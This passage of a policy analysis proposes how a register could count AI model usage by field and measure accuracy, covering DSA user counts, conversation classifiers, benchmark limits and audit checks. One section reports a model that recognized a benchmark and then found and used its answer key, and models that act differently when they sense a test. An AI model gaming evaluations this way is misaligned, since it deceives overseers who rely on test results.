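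OpenAI counts only recipients of "ChatGPT search", the features that look things up online. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a whole, calling it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine, as Pinsent Masons reports. Someone who only asks ChatGPT to rewrite emails may therefore be missing from OpenAI's count. This didn't affect the designation, because the search features alone were far over the threshold, but it could affect the EU's supervisory fee, which depends on the same counts.

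The figure has also grown fast. Search Engine Land reported 41.3 million recipients for the six months to March 2025, up from 11.2 million in the six months before. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page now gives 185.6 million for the six months to September 30, 2026. It adds that nobody should rely on the number except to comply with the act, so a register could not simply copy it.

### The Technius case

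On October 14, 2026, the EU's General Court decided a case about how to count a platform's users. Technius, the company behind the adult video platform Stripchat, had asked the court to annul its designation under the Digital Services Act. According to The Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026), Technius started from its total number of visitors and removed duplicates where one person had used several devices. It then cut the result by 49%, its "bounce rate", to exclude people who had left after looking at one page, which gave about 31 million.

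The Commission rejected the last step, saying that the figure for unique visitors already excluded people who had barely used the site, so the cut removed them a second time. Without the cut, the total was about 62 million, well over the threshold of 45 million, and the Commission designated the platform. In August 2024, Technius revised its method and arrived at about 37 million for the same period. Both of its figures were under the threshold.

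The court sided with the Commission on each of the main points:

- The Commission may reject a company's figure if it gives sufficient reasons, even though it has never prescribed a method.
- It didn't have to work out a better bounce rate or the effect of VPNs, because Technius had not done that analysis either.
- The revised figure of 37 million came too late, since a designation rests on the data available when the Commission makes it.
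- Technius could not rely on Google Trends, which counts searches, because it hadn't raised that evidence before the decision. The data would also have missed people who went straight to the site.

Technius also complained that ten working days was too short to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings. The court disagreed, because a platform that has to publish its user numbers should already have the data. Technius can appeal on points of law until about December 24.

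A token count would avoid part of this dispute, because the provider can count the tokens from a phone and a laptop without working out whether both devices belong to the same person. But the main disagreement was about what to subtract. Subtracting the 49% bounce rate from 62 million leaves just under 32 million, so that deduction accounts for nearly the whole gap between the Commission's figure and the company's first one. A token count allows similar deductions, for failed requests, automatic retries, test traffic, and cached or reasoning tokens. A return should start with the total number of tokens processed and show each deduction on its own line, so that if the office rejects one, it can add that line back without estimating anything.

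The court held that EU law doesn't require a prescribed method, and that leaving companies some discretion is lawful. That can work for a threshold, where the choice of method affects only the few companies near 45 million. It would work badly for market shares. Suppose three providers each process 100 billion tokens, and one uses its own method to deduct half. The shares become 40%, 40% and 20% instead of a third each, so the other two companies pay more. The regulation should set the method for a volume register before the first return is due.

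Late corrections also need a different rule. The Commission had to make a single decision about Technius, so it made sense to hold the company to the data it had supplied by then. A registrant will file every quarter and will sometimes find honest mistakes. The regulation could let it correct a return for, say, 90 days, after which the figures would be final for calculating fees. The office should keep both the original and the correction, because a company that often revises its numbers downwards just before the deadline may be worth checking.

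## Sorting volume by domain

A provider can learn which fields its models are used in by having a language model classify a sample of conversations, or by asking each business customer to declare what it uses the model for. Only classification works for a chatbot that people use directly, since few of them would fill in a form before asking a question.

### How the labs classify conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that lets Anthropic study how people use its model Claude without anyone reading their conversations. Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights, and explains the steps in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). Suppose someone asks Claude whether ibuprofen is safe with their blood pressure tablets.

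1. Sample. The tool draws this conversation at random, along with perhaps 250,000 others.
2. Summarize. Claude reads the conversation and answers a fixed set of questions that researchers wrote, such as what task the user is working on. The answer might be "checking whether two medicines are safe together".
3. Cluster. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together, and then groups the ones that are near each other. Claude writes a name and a short description for each group, such as "questions about drug interactions".
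4. Aggregate. The tool drops any group with too few conversations or accounts and counts the rest. Researchers see the descriptions and the counts, but never the conversations.

This spring, Anthropic let three teams from Stanford, Oxford and the nonprofit evaluator METR design their own studies with the tool. Anthropic then gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to identify a user from the results, and they could not.

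The clustering step suits exploration better than official returns. Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data produce different groups, and that one topic can end up in several groups because Claude worded its summaries differently. If "drug interactions" were a separate group in one quarter and part of "nutrition" in the next, a provider's health volume would appear to fall although usage had not changed. Anthropic recommends a fixed list of categories for measuring how common something is. With a fixed list, the tool skips the clustering and tallies the answers.

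OpenAI already sorts ChatGPT messages using fixed lists of categories. According to its *Download data and methodology*, it sampled 100,000 conversations for each month from July 2024 to December 2025, or 1.8 million in all. One language model removes personal details from the text. After the system separates the messages from users' accounts, another model assigns each message to a category, using up to ten earlier messages as context. OpenAI also adds a little random noise to the published totals so that nobody can use them to work out what a particular person wrote. The series now runs to September 2026.

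A sample of 100,000 is large enough for most purposes. If a field's true share is 3%, sampling error alone would normally keep the estimate between 2.9% and 3.1%. But the provider has to spread the sample over the whole reporting period, because usage changes from day to day. In its June 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the U.S. filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Anthropic's earlier reports each used a single week of data, while the new system samples every day.

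### How the categories change the result

The published studies mostly sort use by categories other than field. The table compares ChatGPT figures from United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* with two sets of Claude figures, one from The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* (2026), which covers a million conversations from February, and one from the June report.

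| Data | Sorted by | Largest shares |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | What the user wants | Practical guidance 29%, seeking information 24%, writing 24% |
| Claude, February 2026 | Occupational task | Coding 35% |
| Claude, June 2026 report | Type of output | Explanations 17%, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11% |

Code and other technical work made up only about a sixth of conversations in the June report, half of coding's share in the February data. People were still asking Claude about software, and Anthropic also reports that computer and mathematical occupations account for about 30% of Claude's usage. A programmer's question about why a program crashes counts as coding when Anthropic sorts conversations by occupational task, but probably as an explanation when it sorts them by output.

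Some of the gap may come from which products were counted. The February sample included API traffic, while the June figures for output cover only the chatbot and Cowork, an agent for longer tasks. Anthropic (2026) also combined the chatbot and the API in its January report. Leaving out a product can noticeably change the shares, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) puts data analysis at 33.7% of researchers' sessions on Claude but 48.1% on Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

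The table gives no share for health. The ibuprofen question could be classed as practical guidance or seeking information in the ChatGPT study, and as an explanation or guidance in Anthropic's. A register needs categories based on subject matter, because the harm from a wrong answer depends much more on whether it concerned a drug dose or a film than on whether it came as a paragraph or a spreadsheet. The register's office should publish one short list of fields, with definitions and borderline examples, and require every provider to use it. The list also needs a "none of these" option. Anthropic found that when Claude has to make a judgment about every conversation, it makes one even where the text contains very little evidence.

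A field's share of conversations can also differ greatly from its share of tokens. In the June report, work conversations that build an app use more than three times as many tokens as the median, and a typical explanation uses about a fifth of the median, so the app takes roughly 15 times as many tokens as the explanation. If a provider handles 10 app-building conversations and 90 explanations, app building is 10% of its conversations but about 63% of its tokens. Health questions may often be short, since conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks. A provider should therefore add up the tokens in the sampled conversations field by field, because multiplying its total tokens by each field's share of conversations would give the wrong answer.

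### Correcting for classification errors

Even a good classifier can badly overstate a small field's share of requests. Suppose a provider handles 10,000 requests, of which 3% concern health, and its classifier catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 270 of the 300 health requests and 194 of the 9,700 others, so about four in ten flagged requests have nothing to do with health. The provider reports 464 health requests, or 4.6% of the total, which is more than one and a half times the true share.

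A provider that knows its classifier's error rates can correct the total. Let p be the true share, r the reported share, s the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. The reported share combines the health requests that the classifier catches with the other requests that it wrongly flags:

r = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (r − f)/(s − f)

In the example, (0.0464 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02) = 0.03, the true share.

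The same classifier would understate large fields, though by a smaller proportion. It would measure a field with a true share of 30% at 28.4%. Uncorrected returns would therefore tend to overstate small fields, such as medicine or law, and understate the largest ones.

The correction depends on accurate error rates. Suppose the provider believes that f is 2%, but the rate on its real traffic is 3%. The reported share is then 5.6%, and the formula gives 4.1%. If the real rate is 1%, the formula gives 1.9%. An error of one percentage point in f changes the result by more than a third in either direction, far more than the sampling error does.

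Mistakes of this size are quite possible, because both companies have tested their methods on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that users agreed to share. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic does. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that some questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations. Such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read those conversations. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of the Oxford team's questions because it strongly suspected that bad wording had made them misleading.

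The false-positive rate can also change while the classifier stays the same. The classifier is more likely to misclassify questions about exercise or sick pets as health questions than it is to misclassify computer code. If a provider wins a large fitness app as a customer, f goes up, and a correction based on last year's rate will overstate health volume.

If the reported share is lower than f, the formula gives a negative answer, which is impossible. A reported share of 1.5% in the example would become −0.6%, and the provider could conclude only that the field is small or that its error rates are wrong. If s is close to f, the formula divides by a number near zero, so small errors in the rates produce large errors in the result. In that case, the classifier can hardly tell health requests from others, and the provider needs a better one. Even when the correction works, it fixes only the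 total and can't show which of the 464 requests were really about health, so it wouldn't help a court that needed to classify a particular request.

The best way to measure s and f is to have people label real requests from each provider's traffic, with the users' consent. Measuring a false-positive rate of 2% to within 0.3 percentage points would require labeling about 8,400 requests that aren't about health. That is manageable once a year, though the users who consent may not be typical. Providers can't use Anthropic's published estimate that roughly 3% of conversations don't clearly fit the description of their group instead, because it covers errors across all topics and doesn't show how often the tool mistakes other subjects for health.

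### What the classifiers miss

The biggest gap in the published data is business use. The outside studies of Claude excluded Anthropic's Team, Enterprise and API customers. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes enterprise accounts and the coding agent Codex, so the company says it probably underrepresents business and technical use. OpenAI's method also excludes deleted conversations and users who have opted out of training. These exclusions are partly a choice, since Anthropic's Economic Index does classify API traffic sent directly to the company. The index still omits requests that customers make through Amazon's and Google's clouds, which brought in nearly half of Anthropic's sales in 2025.

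Some content is gone before anyone can classify it. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it won't keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. A classifier that works on stored conversations therefore misses this traffic. OpenAI says the organizations it works with handle sensitive material, including health data and financial records, so the missing requests may well be concentrated in the fields that matter most for liability.

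A provider could still classify each request while processing it and keep only a running total for each field. OpenAI already runs automated safety checks on individual requests from these customers. In August it previewed a system that looks for misuse across a customer's related requests and shows OpenAI's staff only the type and severity of a problem. A similar system could return a request's field. But the customers agreed to safety checks, not to market statistics, so any law requiring these totals should do so explicitly.

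Requests that belong to more than one field cause a different error. A request for help with a letter to a health insurer that has refused to pay for an operation involves medicine, law and insurance, but Anthropic's tool puts each conversation in a single group. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai span several topics. If health is the main topic of 3% of all conversations and a secondary topic in a tenth of the mixed ones, counting only main topics would miss a quarter of the conversations that involve health.

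Anthropic's November study of scientific research, which covered 207,049 Claude and Claude Code sessions, shows the same problem. Generating ideas and hypotheses accounted for only 4.2% of sessions on Claude and 2.1% on Claude Code, although scientists ranked it as the most important to their results. EconoTimes reports that one possible reason is that people develop ideas during sessions that the classifier labels as something else. Providers should be able to count a request under two domains in their returns, and should state how many requests they counted this way. Anyone who needs shares that add up to 100% can then split the overlap.

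A developer's classifier can't reach downloaded models either, though a cloud company that hosts one could classify the requests it handles.

### How little companies disclose now

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual academic score out of 100, gives a company one point for disclosing how much people use its model and another for providing a representative, anonymized dataset that sorts queries into categories. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the average score across 13 companies fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Usage was among the most opaque areas, along with training data, training computing and the models' effects on the economy. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

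The fall in scores overstates how much more secretive companies have become, because the test became harder. Wan and colleagues introduced 55 new indicators, kept only nine unchanged, and scored a different set of companies. Some companies did disclose less, though. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The team scored the companies in the summer of 2025, so the index also doesn't cover this year's usage studies.

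Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) is more positive about usage. It rates the leading organizations' progress on sharing usage information as "significant", and other organizations' progress as "limited" in one summary table and "moderate" in the other. These findings don't really conflict with the index, since a few companies can publish detailed studies while the average stays low. Partnership on AI also concludes that providers that host their own services can track how and why people use them without compromising privacy. That weakens the argument that a return by field would have to expose users, though less so when the provider doesn't keep customers' content.

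More voluntary publication wouldn't by itself make the figures comparable. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers publish regular reports in a standard format, and drew lessons from similar reports by social media companies. Those companies mostly chose their own measures and methods, so outsiders couldn't easily compare the reports. New voluntary reporting declined steeply after 2021. Under the common requirements set by the EU's Digital Services Act, X reported more than 2,000 content moderators whose main language was English and at most two whose main language was Polish.

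Bommasani and colleagues compared their 100 proposed items with six government policies, including the EU AI Act, and found 57 that none of the policies covered. A volume register could adopt the proposal's format, but the register's office would still have to choose the fields.

### Whether customers should report instead

A lawmaker could require the deployer, the business that builds a model into its product or its work, to report usage. The best reason is that the deployer knows what the model is for. The company that built an app can usually tell whether the question "Is 40 mg twice a day all right?" came from a nurse, a vet or a student doing homework, but a provider can't determine this by running a classifier on the question. The deployer may also have the conversations when the provider has kept nothing, and it is the only company with records when it runs a downloaded model. It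 is also better placed to learn what people did with the answers, which would help in measuring error rates by field.

Wan and colleagues give a developer credit for an item if the developer discloses that it lacks the information and names the company that has it. A register could apply the same rule to blank entries, so that the office would know which company to ask.

The main objection to having deployers report is that there are so many of them. Dozens of providers might have to register, but a single provider can have thousands of business customers, many of them small. The office would have to find them all, teach them the definitions and chase late returns. Two deployers could also report the same tokens if one sold a service to the other. And when people use a provider's own chatbot, the provider is the deployer, so having deployers report would make no difference.

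Customers' answers would also contain errors. If a hospital group declared its field as health and used 60 billion tokens a year, 50 billion of them for staff rotas and invoices, its declaration would overstate health use sixfold. A declaration would be better if it covered both industry and business function, as OpenAI's Enterprise Signals data do, rather than industry alone. Customers may also slant their answers. If health carried a higher charge that providers passed on, the maker of a symptom checker would have a reason to call its app "wellness". Providers would have the same incentive when they sort the requests themselves.

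It would probably be most practical for the provider to file the return and its business customers to supply part of the information. When a customer sets up an app, it would choose a field from the office's list, and the provider would add up the tokens it already bills to that app. The supermarket would choose food for its recipe app and retail for an app that writes product descriptions. Nobody would have to read the requests, so this would also work for customers whose content the provider doesn't keep. Customers that buy through a cloud company would declare their fields to that company, which would pass on the totals by field without customers' names, to protect its trade secrets.

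Providers would use classifiers to sort traffic from their own chatbots and a sample of the business traffic they retain. If 40% of requests from an app declared as retail were about health, the provider could ask the customer to correct the declaration. Only the largest deployers would need to give a fuller breakdown of their use. The roughly 375 Google cloud customers that each processed more than a trillion tokens in a year would be a manageable group to start with. A business that runs a downloaded model would file its own return once its volume passed a similar threshold.

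## Reporting accuracy

If a provider reported only "health: 97%" as the accuracy figure in its return, the register's office would learn little. A model's score can vary widely with the questions, the version tested, whether it can search the web, how many tries it gets and who marks the answers.

### What the figure depends on

*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) collects scores that developers had published by August. The Indian model Sarvam-105B scored 90.6% on MMLU, an older set of exam-style questions that are now easy for the best models. It scored 11.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, even with access to tools. Neither score measures how often the model would give a patient a wrong answer.

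Even a test on the right subject covers only a few of the questions people might ask. *New Report*, from the U.S. government's measurement institute, NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on the fixed questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on the wider range of similar questions. A register needs generalized accuracy, which has a larger margin of error because the estimate also depends on which questions were in the test. If a model answers 97% of 500 health questions correctly, the usual 95% margin is about 1.5 points either way, so its true error rate could be between 1.5% and 4.5%. That margin also assumes the 500 questions are a random sample of what people ask, which exam questions aren't.

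The answer key can be wrong too. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested 12 models on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks, and all 12 missed the same 107. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, checked the answer keys and flagged 65 of those 107 as wrong, outdated or ambiguous. Removing these and 60 other doubtful questions left the ranking of the models unchanged, so the faults hardly matter for choosing the best model, but they matter a lot for counting errors. The 65 questions are about 2% of the test, so if a model's reported error rate is 3%, a bad key could account for most of it.

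Another language model often marks a model's answers to open-ended questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking automated marking against human judgment on a representative sample. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the EU, the UK and the US. When a model is nearly always right, small marking errors have a large effect on its measured error rate. If the marker wrongly fails 1% of correct answers and makes no other mistakes, a true error rate of 3% is measured as almost 4%.

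Web search can change the result by much more. *AusClinBench* (2026) tests models on current Australian clinical policy. In a July run of ten models, all ten scored higher with search on, between 84% and 95%. The researchers could classify 153 of the wrong answers given without search. About two-thirds of these stated an Australian rule that was no longer in force, and 22% stated another country's rule. A provider whose chatbot searches for only some questions would therefore need two scores, weighted by how often it searches. A score from American medical questions would also be a poor guide to a model's accuracy in Australia.

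### One try or many

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently models answer, which ordinary scores don't measure. They tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that don't have steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and variants.

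This doesn't mean that 14% of their answers were wrong. The single-try score is the right one for counting errors across millions of users, because each user normally gets one answer. The consistency score matters more to a clinic that tests a model on a few dosing questions, sees it get them right, and then uses it thousands of times.

Neither score estimates accuracy in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. The exam does show that a provider's best model may be a poor guide to the cheaper ones that probably handle much of its traffic. The least consistent model solved about 99% of the families at least once in several tries, but only about 19% every time.

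Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less there than with text. If a provider tested its models' health accuracy only with written questions, the score would not cover users who send photographs, such as a picture of a rash.

Changing the wording has a similar effect. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reworded questions from six benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the median model answered 93.8% of questions correctly in the original wording, 77.8% in every wording, and 97.8% in at least one. The original wording didn't systematically help or hurt the models, so an average over many questions can stay fairly stable when the questions are reworded. But a provider that could choose the wording of each question would have plenty of room to improve its score.

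### From exam questions to patients

Some of the strongest evidence on how test scores relate to real use comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what they should do. Some participants had to consult one of three models. The others could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

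When given the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using those models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the group without them. Standard test questions didn't predict these results. On licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, a model could score over 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. Simulated patients, played by another language model, did better than the real participants, and their results correlated only weakly with the participants'.

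The study tested three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) that are far behind today's best, and its participants were acting out an illness. The 34.5% is therefore not an estimate of what happens when people ask a current chatbot about their own symptoms. A newer model might ask better follow-up questions and close much of the gap, but its exam score would not be enough to tell whether it had.

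In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) used the same study's data to work out where accuracy was lost.

| Test conditions | Relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Model answers one message written by doctors | 95% |
| Model answers one message written by patients | 83% |
| Model talks with patients over several messages | 64% |
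| Patients give their own answer after talking with the model | 34% |

The first two drops, which total 31 points, concern the messages that reach the model, so a better test could detect them. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. The last drop, 30 points, depends on what people do with the model's answers, and only a trial with real users can measure that. Raman and colleagues warn that the split between the first two drops depends on the order of calculation, and that the numbers may not apply elsewhere.

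A register should aim for the third row. The office could recruit ordinary people to describe medical problems in their own words and let the model ask them questions. Holding providers responsible for the last 30 points would be harder to justify, because some users received good advice and ignored it. But providers share some of the blame, since the models suggested about two possible conditions per conversation and only a third of the suggestions were correct, so users had trouble telling which to believe.

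### Models that recognize a test

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed from the style of some questions that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, and had then found and used the answer key. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this case along with evidence from inside the models. Anthropic's researchers found signs that a model had recognized a test in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations users had agreed to share.

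Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate on it. The clearest evidence that recognition changes behavior comes from safety tests. When OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organization, suppressed a model's reasoning about whether it was in a test, the model took more covert actions. A model that recognizes a health test might check its answers more carefully than it does for an ordinary user, but it wouldn't know any more medicine.

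An average score can't show whether a model performs differently in tests than in ordinary use. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two hypothetical models. One always succeeds in tests and never in ordinary use, while the other succeeds half the time in both. If the average weights the two settings equally, both models score 50%.

The office would have to measure the difference directly, by asking the same questions in two forms. One version of a question might list four possible drug doses, and the other might be a message from someone at home with a packet of tablets. If a model scored 97% on the first form and 94% on the second, its error rate in ordinary use would be 6%, twice its rate on the test. The two forms would have to be equally difficult, which is hard to arrange because removing the four choices also makes a question harder.

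### Better scores without better service

A provider can report a higher score while its customers get the same answers as before. The best-known way is to train the model on the test questions, by accident or on purpose, so that it partly memorizes the answers. The international network's guidance recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. This protection is temporary, because a provider can record any hidden question the office sends to its computers. The office should therefore write new questions for each round. It could publish the old questions and answers so that providers could challenge mistakes.

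Providers can also raise their scores by choosing favorable settings, which is easier and less clearly cheating. Agarwal and Jain point out that scores depend on the prompts, the tools, and how much reasoning the testers allow. A provider could allow ten minutes of reasoning on each test question but only five seconds on a free user's question. Providers also choose which results to publish. Claude Opus 5 led the models that Agarwal and Jain compared on one hard programming benchmark, but Anthropic had published no scores on three other benchmarks in the survey. The office should set the list of tests and require the default settings that ordinary customers get.

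A provider could also submit a version of its model tuned for the test. Even without tuning, testing only the provider's best model can be misleading. Suppose 30% of a provider's health requests go to a large model that is 98% accurate and 70% go to a small one that is 94% accurate. The provider's overall accuracy is 95.2%, so reporting 98% would leave out more than half of its errors. The office could avoid both problems by buying access to each model through an ordinary customer account, without announcing the test, and weighting the results by each model's share of health requests. The provider would need to supply only the shares.

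Test results also go out of date. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend that testers record the model's version, the date, the settings, the tools and any excluded cases, partly because providers can update a model without telling anyone. Demirer and colleagues found that none of the most-used models on OpenRouter had existed ten months earlier, which suggests that a yearly test would often cover models few people still used. The office could run a full test whenever a provider changes its default model, and a smaller one every quarter to catch unannounced changes.

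### NIST's hidden tests

The United States has started a small program of this kind. In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data their developers haven't seen. Organizations can contribute unpublished datasets and tasks, and developers can submit models. NIST runs the tests and publishes the results with each model's name and a margin of error.

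The program began with three tests and results from a single model. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, one test has 641 trials on controlling quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that hold single electrons. Another has 10,000 trials on images of genetic variants, and the third has 3,000 on spotting public safety events in images. None of these is much like a patient's question about tablets or a tenant's question about an eviction notice. NIST also warns in its *FAQs* against expecting similar results on new data and tasks.

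AITE shows that a public body can keep test data private and score everyone the same way. A hospital could contribute a set of unpublished patient questions, which would bring the program much closer to what a register needs. But participation is voluntary, so a provider that expects a bad result can decline to take part. NIST plans to expand to hundreds of tests in four phases, without fixed dates, and tests models in the order they arrive as its capacity allows. A register would need compulsory, scheduled tests in the same fields that providers use to sort their reported usage.

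### The proposal in India

Agarwal and Jain, who work at the Indian government's identity agency, propose a minimum level of disclosure for models built with public money. The IndiaAI Mission, a government program, supports 12 organizations developing models. Ten of these organizations had published no scores in the eight areas the authors surveyed. The authors stress that this doesn't show the models are weak, since the developers may not have released them, tested them or published the results.

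Their proposal would include:

- a required set of benchmarks, which the government would review regularly as models improve;
- the conditions of each test, including the benchmark's version, the prompts, the tools and the software that ran it;
- independent testing on at least some of the benchmarks;
- new tests when developers update their models;
- public documentation of the methods.

Two authors recommended this, and India hasn't adopted it. It would be easier to enforce than a general register, because the government could make disclosure a condition of receiving computing power, while most large providers don't depend on such support. The list of conditions would suit a register well, but the eight subject areas would have to change because they include programming, cybersecurity and understanding video, which are skills rather than fields of use such as medicine and law.

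### Counting the wrong answers

To estimate how many wrong answers a provider gives in a field, the office would multiply its number of requests by its error rate:

wrong answers = requests × (1 − accuracy)

If a provider reports handling 1 billion health questions a year with 97% accuracy, those figures imply 30 million wrong answers. If its true accuracy is 95%, the number is 50 million, or two-thirds more. If the accuracy figure is correct but the true volume is 1.2 billion, the number rises only to 36 million.

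A two-point mistake in accuracy distorts the estimate more than three times as much as a 20% mistake in volume, and the distortion grows as models improve. If a provider reports 99% accuracy when the true figure is 98%, it hides half of the errors. A provider that wanted to look safer would therefore gain much more by slightly overstating its accuracy than by hiding a few million requests.

The size of the test matters for the same reason. With the 500-question test described earlier, the office could say only that the provider gave between 15 million and 45 million wrong answers. To narrow the margin to 20% either way, it would need about 3,100 questions in each field and an answer key with almost no mistakes. That is feasible for a handful of fields but expensive for dozens, especially if the office has to write new questions for every round.

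Even a perfect count of wrong answers would give them all the same weight. In Bean and colleagues' study, two people sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The model correctly told one to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room. The second answer could kill someone, while a wrong answer about the calories in a banana would probably do no harm. *AusClinBench* sorted wrong answers into outdated, foreign and invented rules, but didn't rate how much harm each would do.

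A regulator that wanted to charge for errors would need a rating of how dangerous they are. It could have doctors read a sample of the wrong answers and mark those that could lead to serious injury if someone followed them. Suppose provider A gives 30 million wrong answers, of which 1% are dangerous, and provider B gives 20 million, of which 3% are. If both handle the same number of questions, B has the better accuracy score but gives 600,000 dangerous answers, compared with 300,000 from A.

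## Checking the returns and protecting them

A registrant that owes money based on the figures it reports has a reason to misreport them, so the register's office needs to check each return against records that the registrant can't easily alter. The office also has to decide who may see the figures, because rivals and researchers can catch errors only in figures they can see.

### Which way a registrant would misreport

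If a fee rises with volume, a provider saves money by reporting fewer tokens. A corrective charge would depend on harmful errors, so the provider would also gain by overstating its accuracy or by reporting health requests under a field with a lower charge. If courts divide damages by market share, a provider benefits from having reported a small share for the field and period the lawsuit covers. It usually can't know that field and period when it files its return, so the safest way to cheat is to underreport in every risky field.

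Suppose provider A handles half of all health requests and its rivals handle the rest. If a court divided $100 million by market share, A should pay $50 million. If A had reported only half of its requests, its share would appear to be a third, so it would pay about $33 million and its rivals would pay about $17 million more than they should. New York's fine of $1,000 a day would hardly deter this, so a penalty for false volume figures should be a multiple of the money saved.

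The same company has reasons to exaggerate its usage to others. Investors like growth, and if the office publishes incidents per million requests, a higher request count makes a provider look safer. The office can therefore require each registrant to explain any difference between its return and the usage figures it gives investors. A listed company that inflates those figures risks a fraud suit from shareholders.

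### What each check can catch

| Check | Best at catching | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Missing paid traffic | Free and internal use |
| Returns from cloud hosts | Missing resales | Direct sales |
| Audited revenue | A large shortfall in paid use | Free use, and small errors |
| Chip capacity | Impossibly high volumes | Low reports from a company whose chips also train models |
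| Outside estimates | Companies missing from the register | Precise amounts |
| On-site examiners | Relabeled or omitted traffic | Whatever they have no time to read |

Billing records are the best place to start because each customer has its own copy of the invoice. The office could pick 50 business customers at random, ask how many tokens they paid for in March, and compare the answers with the provider's records. The provider could hide that usage only by forgoing the revenue or persuading its customers to lie.

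Cloud hosts' returns are useful for a similar reason. A host owes the developer part of each sale, so the developer already watches for sales the host has left out. If both companies file the same figure for resales, it could be badly wrong only if they were colluding.

Knowing a provider's chip capacity does little to reveal underreported usage unless the provider also declares how much of that capacity served customers. If a provider declares that 50,000 chips served customers all year but reports only as many tokens as 10,000 could have produced, it has to explain how the other 40,000 were used.

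### An illustrative reconciliation

The figures in this example are invented. A provider's audited accounts show $5 billion in sales of access to its models, and its customers paid an average of $2 per million tokens. Dividing the sales by the average price gives 2.5 quadrillion tokens for the year.

The office can then estimate how many chips that would take:

chips = tokens × operations per token ÷ operations per chip per year

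A model does roughly two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token, which in many models are only some of the total. With 100 billion active parameters, each token takes about 2 × 10^11 operations, and 2.5 quadrillion tokens take 5 × 10^26. A chip that can do 10^15 operations a second, and runs at 30% of that speed all year, does about 9.5 × 10^21 operations, so the provider would need about 53,000 chips.

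The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Changed from | Changed to | Tokens (quadrillion) | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average price per million tokens | $2 | $5 | 1 | 21,000 |
| | | $0.50 | 10 | 211,000 |
| Active parameters | 100 billion | 20 billion | 2.5 | 11,000 |
| | | 300 billion | 2.5 | 159,000 |
| Chip use | 30% | 50% | 2.5 | 32,000 |
| | | 10% | 2.5 | 159,000 |

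Price matters most because it is the only one of the three that changes the token count, and prices for similar models can differ tenfold. The sales figure matters least because auditors have already checked it.

Errors in the assumed model size and token volume can also cancel out. If the provider really sold a small model with 25 billion active parameters at 50 cents per million tokens, it processed 10 quadrillion tokens but still needed 53,000 chips. The office could confirm the chip count exactly and still be wrong about the volume by a factor of four. It therefore needs the volume and average price for each model, not just for the company as a whole.

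Now suppose the provider's return gives 1.5 quadrillion tokens, 40% less than its sales imply. It might have an honest explanation:

- Its customers paid more than the office assumed. The average price would have to be $3.33, which a sample of invoices would confirm or refute.
- The return's headline figure leaves out cached and reasoning tokens, but customers paid for them. The office should compare sales with all four token counts added together.
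- Only $3 billion came from sales by the token, and the rest came from chatbot subscriptions. That would match the sales figure, but subscribers use tokens too, and the provider would have to show where it had reported them.

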